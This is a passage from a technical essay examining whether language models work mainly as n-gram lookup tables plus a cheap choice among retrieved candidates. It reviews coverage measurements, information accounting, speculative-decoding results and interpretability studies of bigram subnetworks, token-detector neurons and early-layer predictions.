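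Their own data support the objection. They repeated the regressions with n-grams from the wrong corpus, using OpenWebText for models trained on the Pile and vice versa, and the fit barely changed. The correlation therefore can't depend much on the particular counts in a model's training text. This is not conclusive, because both corpora are large collections of mostly English text and their counts for common phrases must be similar. Their transformer, Mamba and RWKV models, which they trained on the same text, also correlated with each other at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards, so two models can correlate strongly without one containing the other.

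Correlations among the predictors cause a similar problem. One of the two measures of similarity in meaning correlated with word frequency at 0.67 to 0.69, and its correlation with the models rose and fell at about the same time as frequency's did. Judged on its own, this correlation would have looked like evidence that the models were tracking meaning. Regression helps separate such overlapping predictors from each other, but it can't separate them from the predictability of the text.

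The objection is much weaker for the early phases. Word frequency predicts text poorly, so a model that closely matches it isn't doing so because both are accurate. And if accuracy were the only cause, we wouldn't expect the correlation with word frequency to fall as the model improves.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by testing Pythia models throughout training on artificial text, which they generated from unigram and bigram models of the Pile. The bigram text matches the Pile's frequencies of adjacent token pairs but has no longer-range structure, so a model that relies only on pairs should predict it well, and a model that relies on longer-range structure should do worse. The loss on the artificial text first fell and then rose, as expected if the models used simple statistics early on and later moved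 beyond them. It fell again late in training, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to the models' growing ability to learn the artificial text's statistics from the text in their context.

For a finished model, the most informative cases are those where the store is wrong. Two accurate predictors will both predict "York" after "New", but there is no reason to expect them to make the same mistakes. If a model repeated errors caused by accidents in its own training counts, and an equally good model trained on other text did not, that would be much better evidence than a high correlation. Even this would not reveal the mechanism, since, as Chang and colleagues warn, a model can give a word the same probability at two points in training for different reasons.

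## Is what remains mostly a choice among retrieved candidates?

When a store's top token differs from the model's, the model's token may still be further down the store's list. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example "London is the biggest city in". Sensible continuations include "England" and "the UK", but a trigram store looks up only "city in", and that row contains places from all over the world. The word "London" would be enough to pick out the right ones. In a case like this, the store seems to rule out most tokens, and the model only has to choose among those that remain.

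The disambiguation argument extends this impression to language models in general.

1. For most contexts, a store returns a short candidate set.
2. The model's answer is usually in that set.
3. Choosing from a short set takes little computation.
4. Therefore, most of what looks like computation in a language model is a cheap choice among retrieved continuations.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which is easy to overlook because a short list sounds easy to choose from. No published study appears to test all three premises together, so the argument has to combine separate pieces of evidence, most of which come from research on other problems, such as generating text faster.

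The first two premises are also hard to satisfy together. A long context has few recorded continuations, so its candidate set is short but more likely to lack the right token. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the Pile, the context had only one recorded continuation for more than half of all tokens, and that continuation was wrong in a quarter of those cases. A bigram row for "the" lists thousands of tokens, so it would almost never lack the right one.

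### Splitting a prediction into two parts

Let S be the candidate set and t a token in it. The model's probability for t is the product of two other probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

p(t | context) = P(S | context) × p(t | context, S)

log p(t | context) = log P(S | context) + log p(t | context, S)

P(S | context) is the total probability the model gives to the tokens in S, and p(t | context, S) is t's share of that total. Suppose the context is "She loved to" and the store returns four candidates.

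| Next token | In the candidate set? | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| play | yes | 0.40 |
| climb | yes | 0.20 |
| sing | yes | 0.10 |
| dance | yes | 0.10 |
| all other tokens | no | 0.20 |

The set has a total probability of 0.80, and "climb" has a quarter of it, so the probability of "climb" is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. The same split works in bits, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, where one bit corresponds to a choice between two equally likely options. "Climb" takes 2.32 bits, of which 0.32 are for being in the set and 2 are for the choice within it.

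This equation holds for any set S that contains t, even an arbitrary one such as all tokens with an even number of letters, so being able to split a prediction this way is not evidence that the model first retrieves S and then chooses from it. When t is outside S, the second term has no finite value, so an average of that term leaves out every position where the store fails. Anyone who reports that average should report the failures too.

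The first term is not always negligible, even when the training text contains the context. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) compared the loss on the last token of n-grams that did and did not occur in training, using 5,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. For n-grams longer than ten tokens, the loss was about half as large when the n-gram had occurred in training. But the models also assigned a lot of probability to other tokens, so text sampled from them doesn't always follow the recorded continuations. If S contains only recorded continuations, P(S | context) may be well below 1.

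### Coverage at k

Coverage at k is the share of positions at which the model's top token is among the store's top k candidates:

coverage(k) = positions where the model's top token is in the store's top k / all positions

Coverage at 1 equals top-1 agreement. Coverage never falls as k increases, and it reaches 100% when k equals the vocabulary size, because the candidates then include every token. A coverage figure is therefore meaningless without its k. Back-off can hide this problem, because a lookup that ends at the empty context returns the whole vocabulary, so the position counts as covered unless k limits the list.

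Even with a fixed k, a list of candidates can achieve some coverage without using the context. If the 100 most common tokens make up half of the model's output, a fixed list of those tokens has 50% coverage at k = 100. A store with 60% coverage would improve on that list by only ten percentage points.

The nearest thing to a published measurement comes from work on speculative decoding. In *The N-Grammys*, Stewart, Trager and colleagues (2024) built a bigram store from Mistral 7B in less than a minute by truncated-context prediction. While the model generated text, they looked up the latest token in this store and had the model check the top k candidates in parallel. They found that the model's choice was rarely the store's top candidate but often among its top k, even for small k.

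They report the result as a gain in speed. With 25 candidates, each extended by a second drafted token, the model produced about 50% more tokens per call on a mixture of conversation and programming tasks. That gain puts limits on coverage. Let c be the coverage at 25, and let a be the chance that the second drafted token is also right when the first one is. The average number of tokens per call is

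1 + c + c × a

The 1 is the token that the model produces anyway. If the total is 1.5, then c is 0.5 when a is 0, and 0.25 when a is 1. Coverage at 25 was therefore between 25% and 50%, so at least half of the model's tokens were not among the store's 25 candidates. Coverage in that range can fairly be called "often" if the aim is to save time, but it is too low to support the second premise.

A bigram store is the weakest useful store, however, and truncating the context may have distorted this one. Stores with longer contexts should do much better. Nguyen's back-off store, with up to seven tokens of context, reached 57% at k = 1 on children's stories, which are much easier to predict than program code or open-ended conversation. Nobody seems to have published a curve of coverage against k for such a store on ordinary text, though it would be straightforward to plot.

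### How much of the narrowing is due to retrieval?

A uniform choice from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes 15.6 bits, because 2^15.6 is about 50,000. A uniform choice from 8 candidates takes 3 bits. A store that reduces the vocabulary to 8 candidates therefore removes 12.6 of the 15.6 bits, so retrieval appears to provide about four fifths of the information needed to predict the token.

Starting from the assumption that all 50,000 tokens are equally likely exaggerates the store's contribution, because some tokens are much more common in English than others. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, predicting it from word frequencies alone takes 4.3 bits, so those frequencies account for more than 11 of the 15.6 bits without using any context.

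The division of credit also depends on the order of the steps. The earlier text often narrows down the next token too, and some of its information overlaps with that in the last few words. Suppose the last few words alone leave 8 equally likely tokens, the earlier text alone leaves 50, and both together leave one.

| Order | Bits removed by the last few words | Bits removed by the earlier text |
|---|---|---|
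| Last few words first | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| Earlier text first | 5.6 | 10.0 |

The local lookup accounts for 81% of the narrowing in the first row but only 36% in the second, although the text and the answer are the same in both. The disambiguation argument depends on the first order, in which retrieval comes first and is credited with everything that the two sources share. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer that order. Justifying it would require evidence that the model itself works this way, for instance that its early layers produce a prediction from the last few words and its later layers revise it.

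### Why bits do not measure computation

Even if the accounting were beyond dispute, it would not support the third premise. Suppose a model writes one digit per token and has got as far as

17 × 24 = 4

The full answer is 408, so the next token should be 0. A store that backs off to the last symbol or two will return the ten digits, and a uniform choice among them takes 3.3 bits. By the earlier accounting, retrieval accounts for about 79% of the prediction. But finding the right digit requires three of the four single-digit products in the long multiplication, and the store supplies none of them. The units column gives 7 × 4 = 28, so 2 carries over. The tens column gives 7 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 2 = 20, so the tens digit is 0.

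A large corpus may well contain this product, in which case a longer match would return 0 directly. But there are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, so no corpus could contain more than a tiny fraction of their products. For these larger numbers, choosing among the ten candidate digits still takes at most 3.3 bits, even though a digit in the middle of the answer depends on ten products and the carry from every column to its right.

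Someone who can multiply has no uncertainty here, since the problem completely determines the answer. The 3.3 bits measure the uncertainty of a predictor that sees only the end of the text, not how much work it would take to resolve that uncertainty using the rest.

Other cases show a wider gap between how many bits a choice takes and how hard it is to make. For the question "Does this program ever stop?", the candidates are "yes" and "no", so the choice takes at most one bit, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. Copying a ten-digit phone number from the top of a letter takes about 33 bits if all digits are equally likely, but it is a very simple task.

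An n-gram store can fail even when the computation needed is trivial. Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, describes the even process, a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. After an odd number of 1s, the next symbol must be another 1. After an even number, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A predictor needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. A store with seven symbols of context looks up seven 1s after a run of eight and after a run of nine, so it gives the same prediction for both. Longer contexts help, but blocks can be longer than any fixed context.

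The same thing happens in ordinary language. A trigram store returns the same candidates after "London is the biggest city in" and "The city where Marie Curie was born is the biggest city in", and it leaves the same number of bits unexplained. In the first text, the familiar word "London" is enough to choose among the candidates. To reach "Poland" in the second, a predictor has to combine the facts that Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw is the biggest city in Poland.

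### When the answer is always in the set

If the third premise were true, guaranteeing that the right answer is in the candidate set should solve most of the problem. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tried something close to this in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*. They used a nearest-neighbour store, which represents each context as a vector from inside a model and looks for similar vectors instead of identical strings. They then took a weighted average of the model's own prediction and a distribution built from the tokens that followed the most similar contexts.

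For three sets of questions, the test questions and answers were put into the store, so that the correct answer was always among the retrieved neighbours. The table compares Llama-3-8B alone with Llama-3-8B plus this store.

| Questions | Perplexity, model alone | Perplexity with store | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 255.8 | 9.4 | 55.8% | 95.6% |
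| Natural Questions (web searches) | 112.6 | 8.9 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| HotpotQA (combining two facts) | 158.3 | 8.2 | 25.1% | 49.9% |

With the store, perplexity is about eight or nine on all three sets, equivalent to a uniform choice among that many tokens, or a little over 3 bits. By this measure, the remaining choices are almost equally hard, but the answers were nearly all right on the first set and only about half right on the others. The comparison is loose because OpenbookQA offers a few answers to choose from, while the other two sets require the model to write one.

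Their examples from ordinary retrieval show how the choice goes wrong. For the question "who is the largest supermarket chain in the uk?", similar passages continued with "Asda", "Tesco" and the beginning of "Morrisons". The correct answer, Tesco, was in the set, but the combined prediction was Asda. All three names fit after "supermarket giant", and choosing between them requires knowing which company is bigger. Another question asks for the total number of instruments when someone has three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The retrieved contexts all continued with a number, but the prediction was 10 instead of 11. The model on its own answered both questions correctly, so it was doing something that a vote among similar contexts could not.

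This is good evidence that the right answer can be among the retrieved candidates and still not be chosen, but it isn't a clean test of how hard the choice is. Geng and colleagues' main experiments gave the store's distribution a weight of at most 0.3. If the weight was similar here, a confident mistake by the model could outweigh a correct neighbour. They looked for better weights, but with ordinary retrieval, where the best weight was close to zero. Retrieval also returned up to 2,048 neighbours, so the choice wasn't from a short list.

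More recent systems that store notes for a language model to consult have the same weakness. *MemFail* (2026) describes cases in which the system retrieves the correct note and the model still answers wrongly. In one, the note gives a habit of someone called Marek and the seven-year threshold at which it applies. The situation in the question meets the threshold, but the model answers that the outcome is probable, not guaranteed. In another, someone uses bookmarks in a certain way only in autumn, and the model answers a question about March with "maybe" when the answer is no. If "yes", "no" and "maybe" are the only candidates and are equally likely, choosing among them takes 1.6 bits. These individual cases show that the last step can fail, but not how often it does.

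### Positions on retrieval and computation

Several writers describe language models as retrieval systems, but they disagree about what counts as retrieval, and not all of them would accept the disambiguation argument.

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls language models n-gram models "on steroids" and describes what they do as approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns records exactly as stored, a language model reconstructs a completion word by word, with no guarantee that the result matches anything in its training text. He counts GPT-3.5 as roughly a 3,001-gram model because it predicts each token from about 3,000 earlier ones.

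That label describes only how much text the model can use. A table with 3,000-token contexts would find almost no matches in new text, so calling a model a 3,001-gram model doesn't make it a store in any useful sense. Kambhampati's experimental evidence is stronger. His group tested models on Blocks World, a standard set of planning puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of them, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the group gave the objects and actions unfamiliar names. Ordinary planning programs were unaffected. The test is well designed because the renaming makes familiar passages harder to find without changing the logic of the puzzles, and the drop shows that GPT-4 depended heavily on familiar wording. The results date from 2023 at the latest, however, and may not hold for current models.

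Kambhampati could reply that a higher score would not change his point. A model that has practised on enough similar puzzles will guess well, but a plan reached by a shortcut is still a guess unless the system can establish that the plan works. This is a reasonable standard for reasoning, though many people would also fail it. His view also conflicts with the third premise, because he thinks deciding which candidate is right is the part that requires reasoning. He values models as a source of candidate plans but wants separate, reliable programs to check them, because in his group's studies, performance got worse when models checked their own answers.

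*Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026) describes generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis. Shalizi argues that such systems produce text from formulas, that much of human culture is also formulaic, and that formulas are traditional, so generative AI mechanises tradition. His notebook, which he calls working notes that may contain errors, explains the retrieval part in more detail. He credits the psychologist Alison Gopnik with comparing a language model to a library catalogue. In this comparison, prompting the model is something like searching the library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from what follows them. He adds that the model generates new text and lacks the capacity to memorise its whole training corpus.

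The difficulty is deciding which passages are "close". A search for passages close to "17 × 24 = 4" would have to find other unfinished products whose next digit is 0, and identifying them would require multiplication. If similarity can depend on any function of the text, any computation can count as retrieval, and the description rules nothing out. Shalizi doesn't claim that the process is simple, however. He notes that statisticians have known models of this general kind for decades and that none came near the results of current language models, which he thinks is a reason to find out what the new ones do differently.

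Shalizi also proposes a test using Lempel–Ziv compression, the method behind programs such as gzip. It builds a dictionary of strings that recur in a text, which can be used to predict the next symbol. He would like someone to give the dictionary as much memory as a large language model has, build it from the same training text, and put the result in a chatbot. He expects its perplexity to be comparable to the language model's, because with enough data the method compresses as well as any could, although he doubts whether even the web is enough data. It would be more interesting to see how the chatbot's other abilities compared with the language model's. The closest experiment he had found by the end of 2024 used standard gzip, which has far less memory.

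A more speculative view keeps the lookup table but fills it with an enormous number of shallow circuits, each of which performs a short, fixed computation. A quick parallel step then selects the circuits that fit the context. This would explain why models sometimes try one standard approach after another without learning much from the failures. However, a stored circuit that adds two numbers is a computation, so a table of circuits is very different from a table of continuations. Enough shallow circuits in sequence can also compute anything, since a single logic gate is a shallow circuit. The view's best defence is its prediction that a model should fail at problems that require many dependent steps unless it can write down the intermediate results. No one has yet counted such circuits or isolated the step that selects them.

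Critics of all these descriptions object that words like "just" and "only" suggest limits that neither the architecture nor the training method implies. Training a model to predict tokens determines what it is rewarded for but leaves open how it produces its predictions. Researchers took apart a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 and found that it converts the numbers into rotations around a circle, a general method that also works for sums missing from its training data. This example shows that a model can be trained only to predict the next token and still compute its answers instead of looking them up. However, the network is tiny and learned nothing else, so it is weak evidence about how often a large model computes its answers when it writes ordinary prose.

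### When a cheap choice is enough

The disambiguation argument works whenever a simple rule can choose among the retrieved candidates using only cues near the end of the text or in the store's own entries.

Copying often meets both conditions. When the n-gram drafter in *Hybrid Spark* finds a match in the text so far, the large model accepts the first proposed token 88% of the time when editing code and 76% of the time on general text. Acceptance rises along the draft. If the model has accepted all the earlier tokens, it accepts the fifteenth 97% of the time when editing code and 96% of the time on general text, so the only real decision is whether to start copying. The developers used a logistic regression to judge matches by simple cues such as length. They fitted it on general text alone, and it still helped on code-editing tasks. A language model could learn to weight n-grams in its prompt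 in a similar way.

These percentages cover only the steps that have a match, and copying is an especially easy choice. Small neural networks give a rougher indication of how often a little computation is enough at other steps. *Multi-Candidate Speculative Decoding* (2024) used draft models with 68 million and 160 million parameters to propose tokens for much larger models. In one comparison, LLaMA-13B accepted 76% of proposals when following instructions and 55% when translating. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA trained further on conversations, accepted 49% and 36%. The lower figures don't necessarily mean that Vicuna was doing more computation, because the draft models had not received the same further training and may just have had a different style. A network with 160 million parameters does far more than look things up, but if it can make the same choice as a model 80 times its size,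 that choice didn't require the larger model's full computation.

A direct test would separate coverage from selection. If a selector always chooses from the store's top k candidates, its agreement with the model is

agreement = coverage(k) × selection accuracy

where selection accuracy is the share of covered positions at which the selector picks the model's token. With a coverage of 95%, a selector that is right 60% of the time reaches only 57% agreement, and one that is right 95% of the time reaches 90%. High coverage alone is compatible with either result.

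The test would need four measurements.

1. Coverage for several small values of k, next to the coverage of a fixed list of the k most common tokens.
2. Selection accuracy for a series of selectors, from one that uses only the store's counts, through one that also knows which words occur earlier in the text, to small neural networks.
3. The same results for hard positions alone, on text that played no part in fitting the selectors.
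4. Results on problems that get harder while the candidate set stays the same size, such as multiplications with more digits or questions that combine more facts.

If coverage is high and a very simple selector nearly matches the model, even at the hard positions, then most of the model's predictions on that text are a simple choice among retrieved candidates. If selection accuracy keeps rising until the selector is almost as large as the model, then choosing among the candidates takes most of the computation. Nguyen gained 21.3 points by choosing among rules in hindsight, but that choice used the model's answer, so the gain doesn't show how much computation is needed to choose without it.

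The fourth measurement matters most for the third premise. Suppose a selector and a model both do well on two-digit multiplication, but only the model does well with four digits. If both had the same ten candidates throughout, the difference could only come from how they choose.

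## Do models contain n-gram tables?

The disambiguation argument assumes that some part of a model returns candidates before the rest chooses among them. A transformer could in principle contain a complete n-gram table. Researchers have found small parts of trained models that predict much as a bigram table would, but the evidence that models use these parts as tables is weaker.

### What a transformer could contain

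*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that for every n-gram model there is a transformer that gives each text exactly the same probability as the n-gram model does. The paper's simplest construction has one layer with n-1 attention heads. For a 4-gram model and the context "quick brown fox", it works as follows.

1. One head attends only to "fox", another only to "brown" and another only to "quick".
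2. The network combines the three tokens into a very long list of numbers, with one entry for every possible three-token context. The entry for "quick brown fox" is 1 and all the others are 0.
3. The readout holds a set of next-token scores for each entry. Multiplying it by the list picks out the scores for "quick brown fox", which give the 4-gram model's probabilities.

In Svete and Cotterell's proof that transformers can represent n-gram models, the readout stores the n-gram table and the attention heads only select the right row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and three-token contexts, the vector that identifies the row would need about 10^14 entries, whereas GPT-2 small's vectors have 768. The proof also uses attention that can ignore most tokens, while standard attention gives every earlier token some weight. Svete and Cotterell expect that standard attention can approximate n-gram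 models, but do not prove it.

A transformer can also implement the same n-gram model in other ways. With n-1 layers and one head per layer, it can pass each token along one position at a time. With less standard components, a single head in a single layer is enough. Svete and Cotterell conclude that there is no standard way to tell from individual components, such as the positions its heads attend to, whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model.

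Their theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and they explicitly don't suggest that real models use these constructions. Other proofs show that networks can also represent finite-state automata, although the most general construction needs a network whose depth grows with the length of the text. These automata include the two-state rule behind the even process, which no n-gram store with a fixed context length can represent. If being able to represent something were evidence of using it, these proofs would be equally good evidence that language models are n-gram tables and that they are something more powerful.

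### Bigram subnetworks

*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) searches trained models for small sets of parameters that would predict like a bigram table if every other parameter were set to zero. It uses continuous sparsification, which learns which parameters to keep without changing their values.

1. Each parameter gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies it.
2. Training adjusts the mask values to reduce a loss with two parts:

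   loss = cross-entropy between the bigram probabilities and the masked model's + λ × average mask value

3. The method gradually pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1, until each parameter is either out or in.

A larger λ produces a smaller subnetwork. The mask doesn't apply to the embeddings, the readout or the normalisation parameters, so every subnetwork includes them. The correlations in the table below are between log-probabilities for the token that actually came next.

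| Model | Parameters kept | Share of the parameters that the mask covers | Subnetwork's correlation with bigrams | Full model's correlation with bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.90 million | 1.1% | 0.952 | 0.624 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.73 million | 0.10% | 0.946 | 0.583 |
| Pythia 160M | 7.24 million | 8.5% | 0.953 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.38 million | 0.17% | 0.959 | 0.632 |

With more parameters, the correlation rose a little further and levelled off at about 10 million parameters, whatever the size of the model.

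The first feed-forward layer contains more of the subnetwork than any other layer. In Pythia 1B, 82% of the subnetwork is in feed-forward layers and 18% is in attention, which makes sense because a bigram prediction needs only the current token. The first layer is also where the model's vectors change most sharply from representing the current token to representing the next one. The subnetworks reproduce this change, much more than random subnetworks of the same size do.

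Subnetworks like these remain in a model's weights long after its predictions have moved beyond the bigram statistics that dominate them early in training. Chang and Bergen estimate that 500,000 of Pythia 1B's parameters could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 of training and 0.919 at the final step, 143,000.

Chang and Bergen also removed the subnetworks from the full models. The loss rose drastically, and the models produced incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token. Removing random sets of parameters with the same size and distribution across the model had almost no effect. This is good causal evidence that the models need the subnetworks.

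Removing the subnetwork makes the whole model fail, but this is weaker evidence that models need it for bigram predictions. If the subnetwork were only a bigram table, we might expect a model without it to do worse on common pairs of words but still use the longer context. Later layers probably depend on the first layer to produce output in a format they can use, so removing the subnetwork would ruin every prediction, including those that have little to do with bigrams.

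The search can also find a bigram predictor in untrained layers. Chang and Bergen replaced all of Pythia 1B's parameters except the embeddings and readout with random numbers, then searched again with no penalty on size. The best mask reached a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 for the trained model. When they randomized the embeddings and readout too, the correlation was 0.896. Much of the bigram information must therefore be in the embeddings and readout, which have about 200 million parameters in Pythia 1B and don't count towards the 0.17%.

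A full bigram table for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion cells, so the subnetwork's 1.4 million parameters could store only a tiny part of it. The subnetwork is better described as a compact function that converts a token's embedding into a bigram prediction. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full model makes this prediction as a step toward its final one.

### Neurons that detect tokens

Individual neurons in the feed-forward layers look more like rows of a table. Each neuron has one set of weights that determines which inputs activate it, and another that determines what it adds to the residual stream when active. These two sets of weights correspond roughly to a row's context and its continuations.

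*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) recorded which neurons were active in OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on over 5 million tokens of text. The paper called a neuron a token detector if it responded to between one and five tokens, almost every time those tokens appeared and almost never otherwise (the threshold was 95% in both cases). The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, all in the first half of the network.

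One neuron responds to variants of "weather" and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", much as a bigram store would. Another responds to variants of "school" and raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district". Neurons that respond to particular bigrams and trigrams showed similar trends, and larger models had more of these specialised neurons.

But over 80% of the token detectors also lower the scores of the tokens that activate them. For example, the "weather" neuron lowers the score of "weather". Voita and colleagues interpret this as removing the current token from the residual stream, which starts out as that token's embedding. An n-gram table wouldn't require this step, so these neurons do more than store continuations.

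The detectors in the largest model cover just over 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of OPT's vocabulary, and different layers mostly cover different tokens. They would be incomplete even as a bigram table. The evidence is also only correlational. Voita and colleagues counted activations and, as in jet expansions, read the promoted tokens off the weights, but they didn't switch the neurons off to see whether predictions changed, so the "weather" neuron might contribute very little to the model's prediction of "patterns".

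### Early guesses and new candidates

If a model retrieves candidates and then chooses among them, its early layers should already favour a few plausible tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) examines this in four open models with a tuned lens, which turns the vectors partway through a network into next-token predictions. The simpler logit lens applies the model's readout directly to these vectors. The tuned lens first applies a linear transformation, fit separately for each layer to make the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final one.

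On Wikipedia text, the early predictions were mostly very common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions after the first layer but only about a third of the final ones. Across the models, roughly 60–80% of the early top predictions had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine", meaning that the model first predicts from overall token frequencies and then revises the prediction as it takes in more context.

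They also measured how early the model's final choice first ranked first. These are approximate averages for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers.

| Token the model finally predicts | Layer |
|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | close to 20 |
| Answer to a factual question, one token long | 15 |
| First token of a three-token answer | 27 |
| Second token of a three-token answer | 20 |
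| Third token of a three-token answer | 12 |

The last three rows are consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that infini-gram is good at completing names but poor at predicting how they begin. The model needs only a few layers to predict "City" after "New York", but most of its layers to predict "New".

These results don't show whether the later layers select from an early set of candidates or add new ones. Suppose the first layer ranks "the" first and the model finally predicts "Paris". "Paris" could have started second or thousandth, and the top-ranked token would change in the same way. The average layers don't show this either, since an average of 16 could mean that every token arrives around layer 16, or that half are there from the start and half arrive at the end.

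Measuring coverage at k on the top k tokens after an early layer would answer the question. If those tokens did no better than a fixed list of common tokens, they would amount to the n-gram table's row for an empty context, and most of the retrieval would still have to happen in later layers.

The pattern is clearer in multiple-choice questions, where the valid answers, such as A, B, C and D, start far down the ranking and reach the top ranks by about the middle of the network. The later layers then select among them. This later stage resembles disambiguation, but the model first uses up to half of its layers to assemble the candidates. The letters also come from the format of the examples in the prompt, so an n-gram store would return them only if it matched that format.

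### Can early readouts be trusted?

The predictions of frequent tokens at early layers could come from the tuned lens instead of the model. If a layer's vector contained no usable information about the next token, the best transformation would ignore the vector and always return the average of the model's final predictions, which is close to overall token frequencies. "The" would then rank near the top everywhere, even though the model had made no such prediction.

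Gupta and colleagues tested for bias in two ways. First, the lens gave frequent tokens about the same average probability in early layers as the model gave them at the end, but a lens that always returned the average prediction would also pass this test. Second, they refitted the lens with the influence of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction. This is better evidence that the vectors themselves favour common tokens, though it covers only one token.

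The logit lens gives the opposite result, with rarer tokens dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its known unreliability there, which is plausible, but it means the finding depends on the choice of lens. Chang and Bergen's results suggest that the tuned lens may have a different problem, showing predictions that the model never makes. When they applied a learned linear transformation directly to Pythia 1B's input embeddings, before any layer had run, the result correlated with bigrams at 0.936, so a lens could get bigram predictions from the embeddings alone.

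Counting how often a model predicts common tokens can't distinguish guesses based on overall token frequency from bigram guesses, because the most likely token after many words is itself common, like "the" after "in".

Gupta and colleagues also support the multiple-choice result with an experiment that doesn't depend on a lens. They ran a model on a question whose answer was "positive" or "negative", copied the vector at the answer position from one layer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late one. In three of the models, the switch occurred at about the layer the tuned lens had indicated, but in Llama3-8B it did not.

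This shows that the vector at the answer position determines the kind of answer only from the middle of the network onwards. Before that, later attention layers can replace its contents with information from the new question. The experiment doesn't test the claim about frequent tokens, and it doesn't show whether the model retrieves or computes its candidates.

### How few components a prediction needs

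If a model simply looked up a continuation, we might expect only a small part of it to be involved. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, reports that in twelve models with up to 7 billion parameters, the median number of components sufficient for a prediction ranged from just two to sixteen.

A component is one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and GPT-2 small has 46,080 of them. Oskin took tokens that the model predicted with a probability of at least 0.3. At the position where the model makes the prediction, he kept a small set of components, set the output of all the others to zero and let the remaining ones recalculate. The set was sufficient if the model still predicted the same token. His search starts from components whose removal changes the prediction, adds others that supply their input until the model predicts the token again, and then drops as many as it can.

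| Model | Predictions with a set found | Median size | Same number of top contributors | Same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 131 of 150 | 6 | 1% | 0% |
| OPT 125M | 141 of 150 | 16 | 7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 102 of 150 | 4 | 8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 47 of 60 | 2 | 21% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 of 60 | 2 | 22% | 0% |

The last two columns show how often other sets of the same size reproduced the prediction. Top contributors are the components that add the most to the predicted token's score.

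Before each search, Oskin checked whether the model would predict the same token with every component at that position switched off. Only the embedding then reaches the readout, along the direct path that Elhage and colleagues compared to a bigram table. Across the twelve models, this path alone gave the same token for only 0% to 5% of predictions, even though the predictions were fairly confident ones. Chang and Bergen's results agree, since the embeddings and readout on their own correlated with bigrams at only 0.31 to 0.68.

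The small sets explain only part of the computation, because Oskin switches components off at one position only and runs the rest of the text through the full model. In the earlier example, "The city where Marie Curie was born is the biggest city in", thousands of components at earlier positions may already have identified the city as Warsaw by the time the model reaches "in". Two attention channels might then be enough to bring the result over and produce "Poland". The count would be two, and it would omit the components that identified the city.

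Oskin acknowledges several other limits. The search uses the known answer at every step, so it shows that a sufficient set exists but can't predict one in advance. The sets also aren't unique. In a GPT-2-style model that he trained, searches from two starting points usually both succeeded, and a fifth of the resulting pairs had no component in common. When he traced a prediction back through the layers, he found that it drew on between 700 and about 11,000 components in total, or roughly 1–3% of each model.

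The size of a set of components doesn't show whether it looks up its answer or computes it. A full adder, the circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry, computes its answer with only five logic gates, while a bigram table can have billions of cells and computes nothing. Distinguishing lookup from computation requires knowing how the components respond as the input changes.

Another of Oskin's experiments comes closer to this. In six models, he collected pairs of passages that ended in the same four tokens but for which the model confidently predicted different next tokens. A store with four tokens of context would return the same row for both. In at least 95% of pairs, the components still raised the losing token's score, but it lost because they raised the predicted token's score by more, typically by three to five points on the model's logarithmic scale. Removing eight of the main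 components that raised the predicted token's score changed the prediction in 30–72% of pairs.

This looks a lot like disambiguation, where both passages have the same candidates and the earlier text determines which one the model predicts. But any plausible runner-up will have a raised score, however the model arrived at it, and the losing token's score may also depend on the earlier text. If we cut both passages to their last four tokens and the losing token's contributors stayed just as active, that would suggest the model retrieves candidates from the short context and then chooses between them.

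### Which findings are causal?

Several of these studies intervene on the model, but a causal experiment doesn't necessarily test for lookup. Their results support a narrower claim than that the model contains an n-gram table.

| Finding | Intervention | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram subnetworks | Removing the parameters, or keeping only them | The model needs them, and they can produce bigram predictions on their own |
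| Token detectors | None | A correlation between neurons and tokens |
| Frequent early guesses | None | A correlation between layers and what a lens reads from them |
| Two stages in multiple-choice questions | Swapping vectors between questions | The later layers fix the kind of answer |
| Small sufficient sets | Switching off everything else at one position | The set can produce the token, given normal processing elsewhere |

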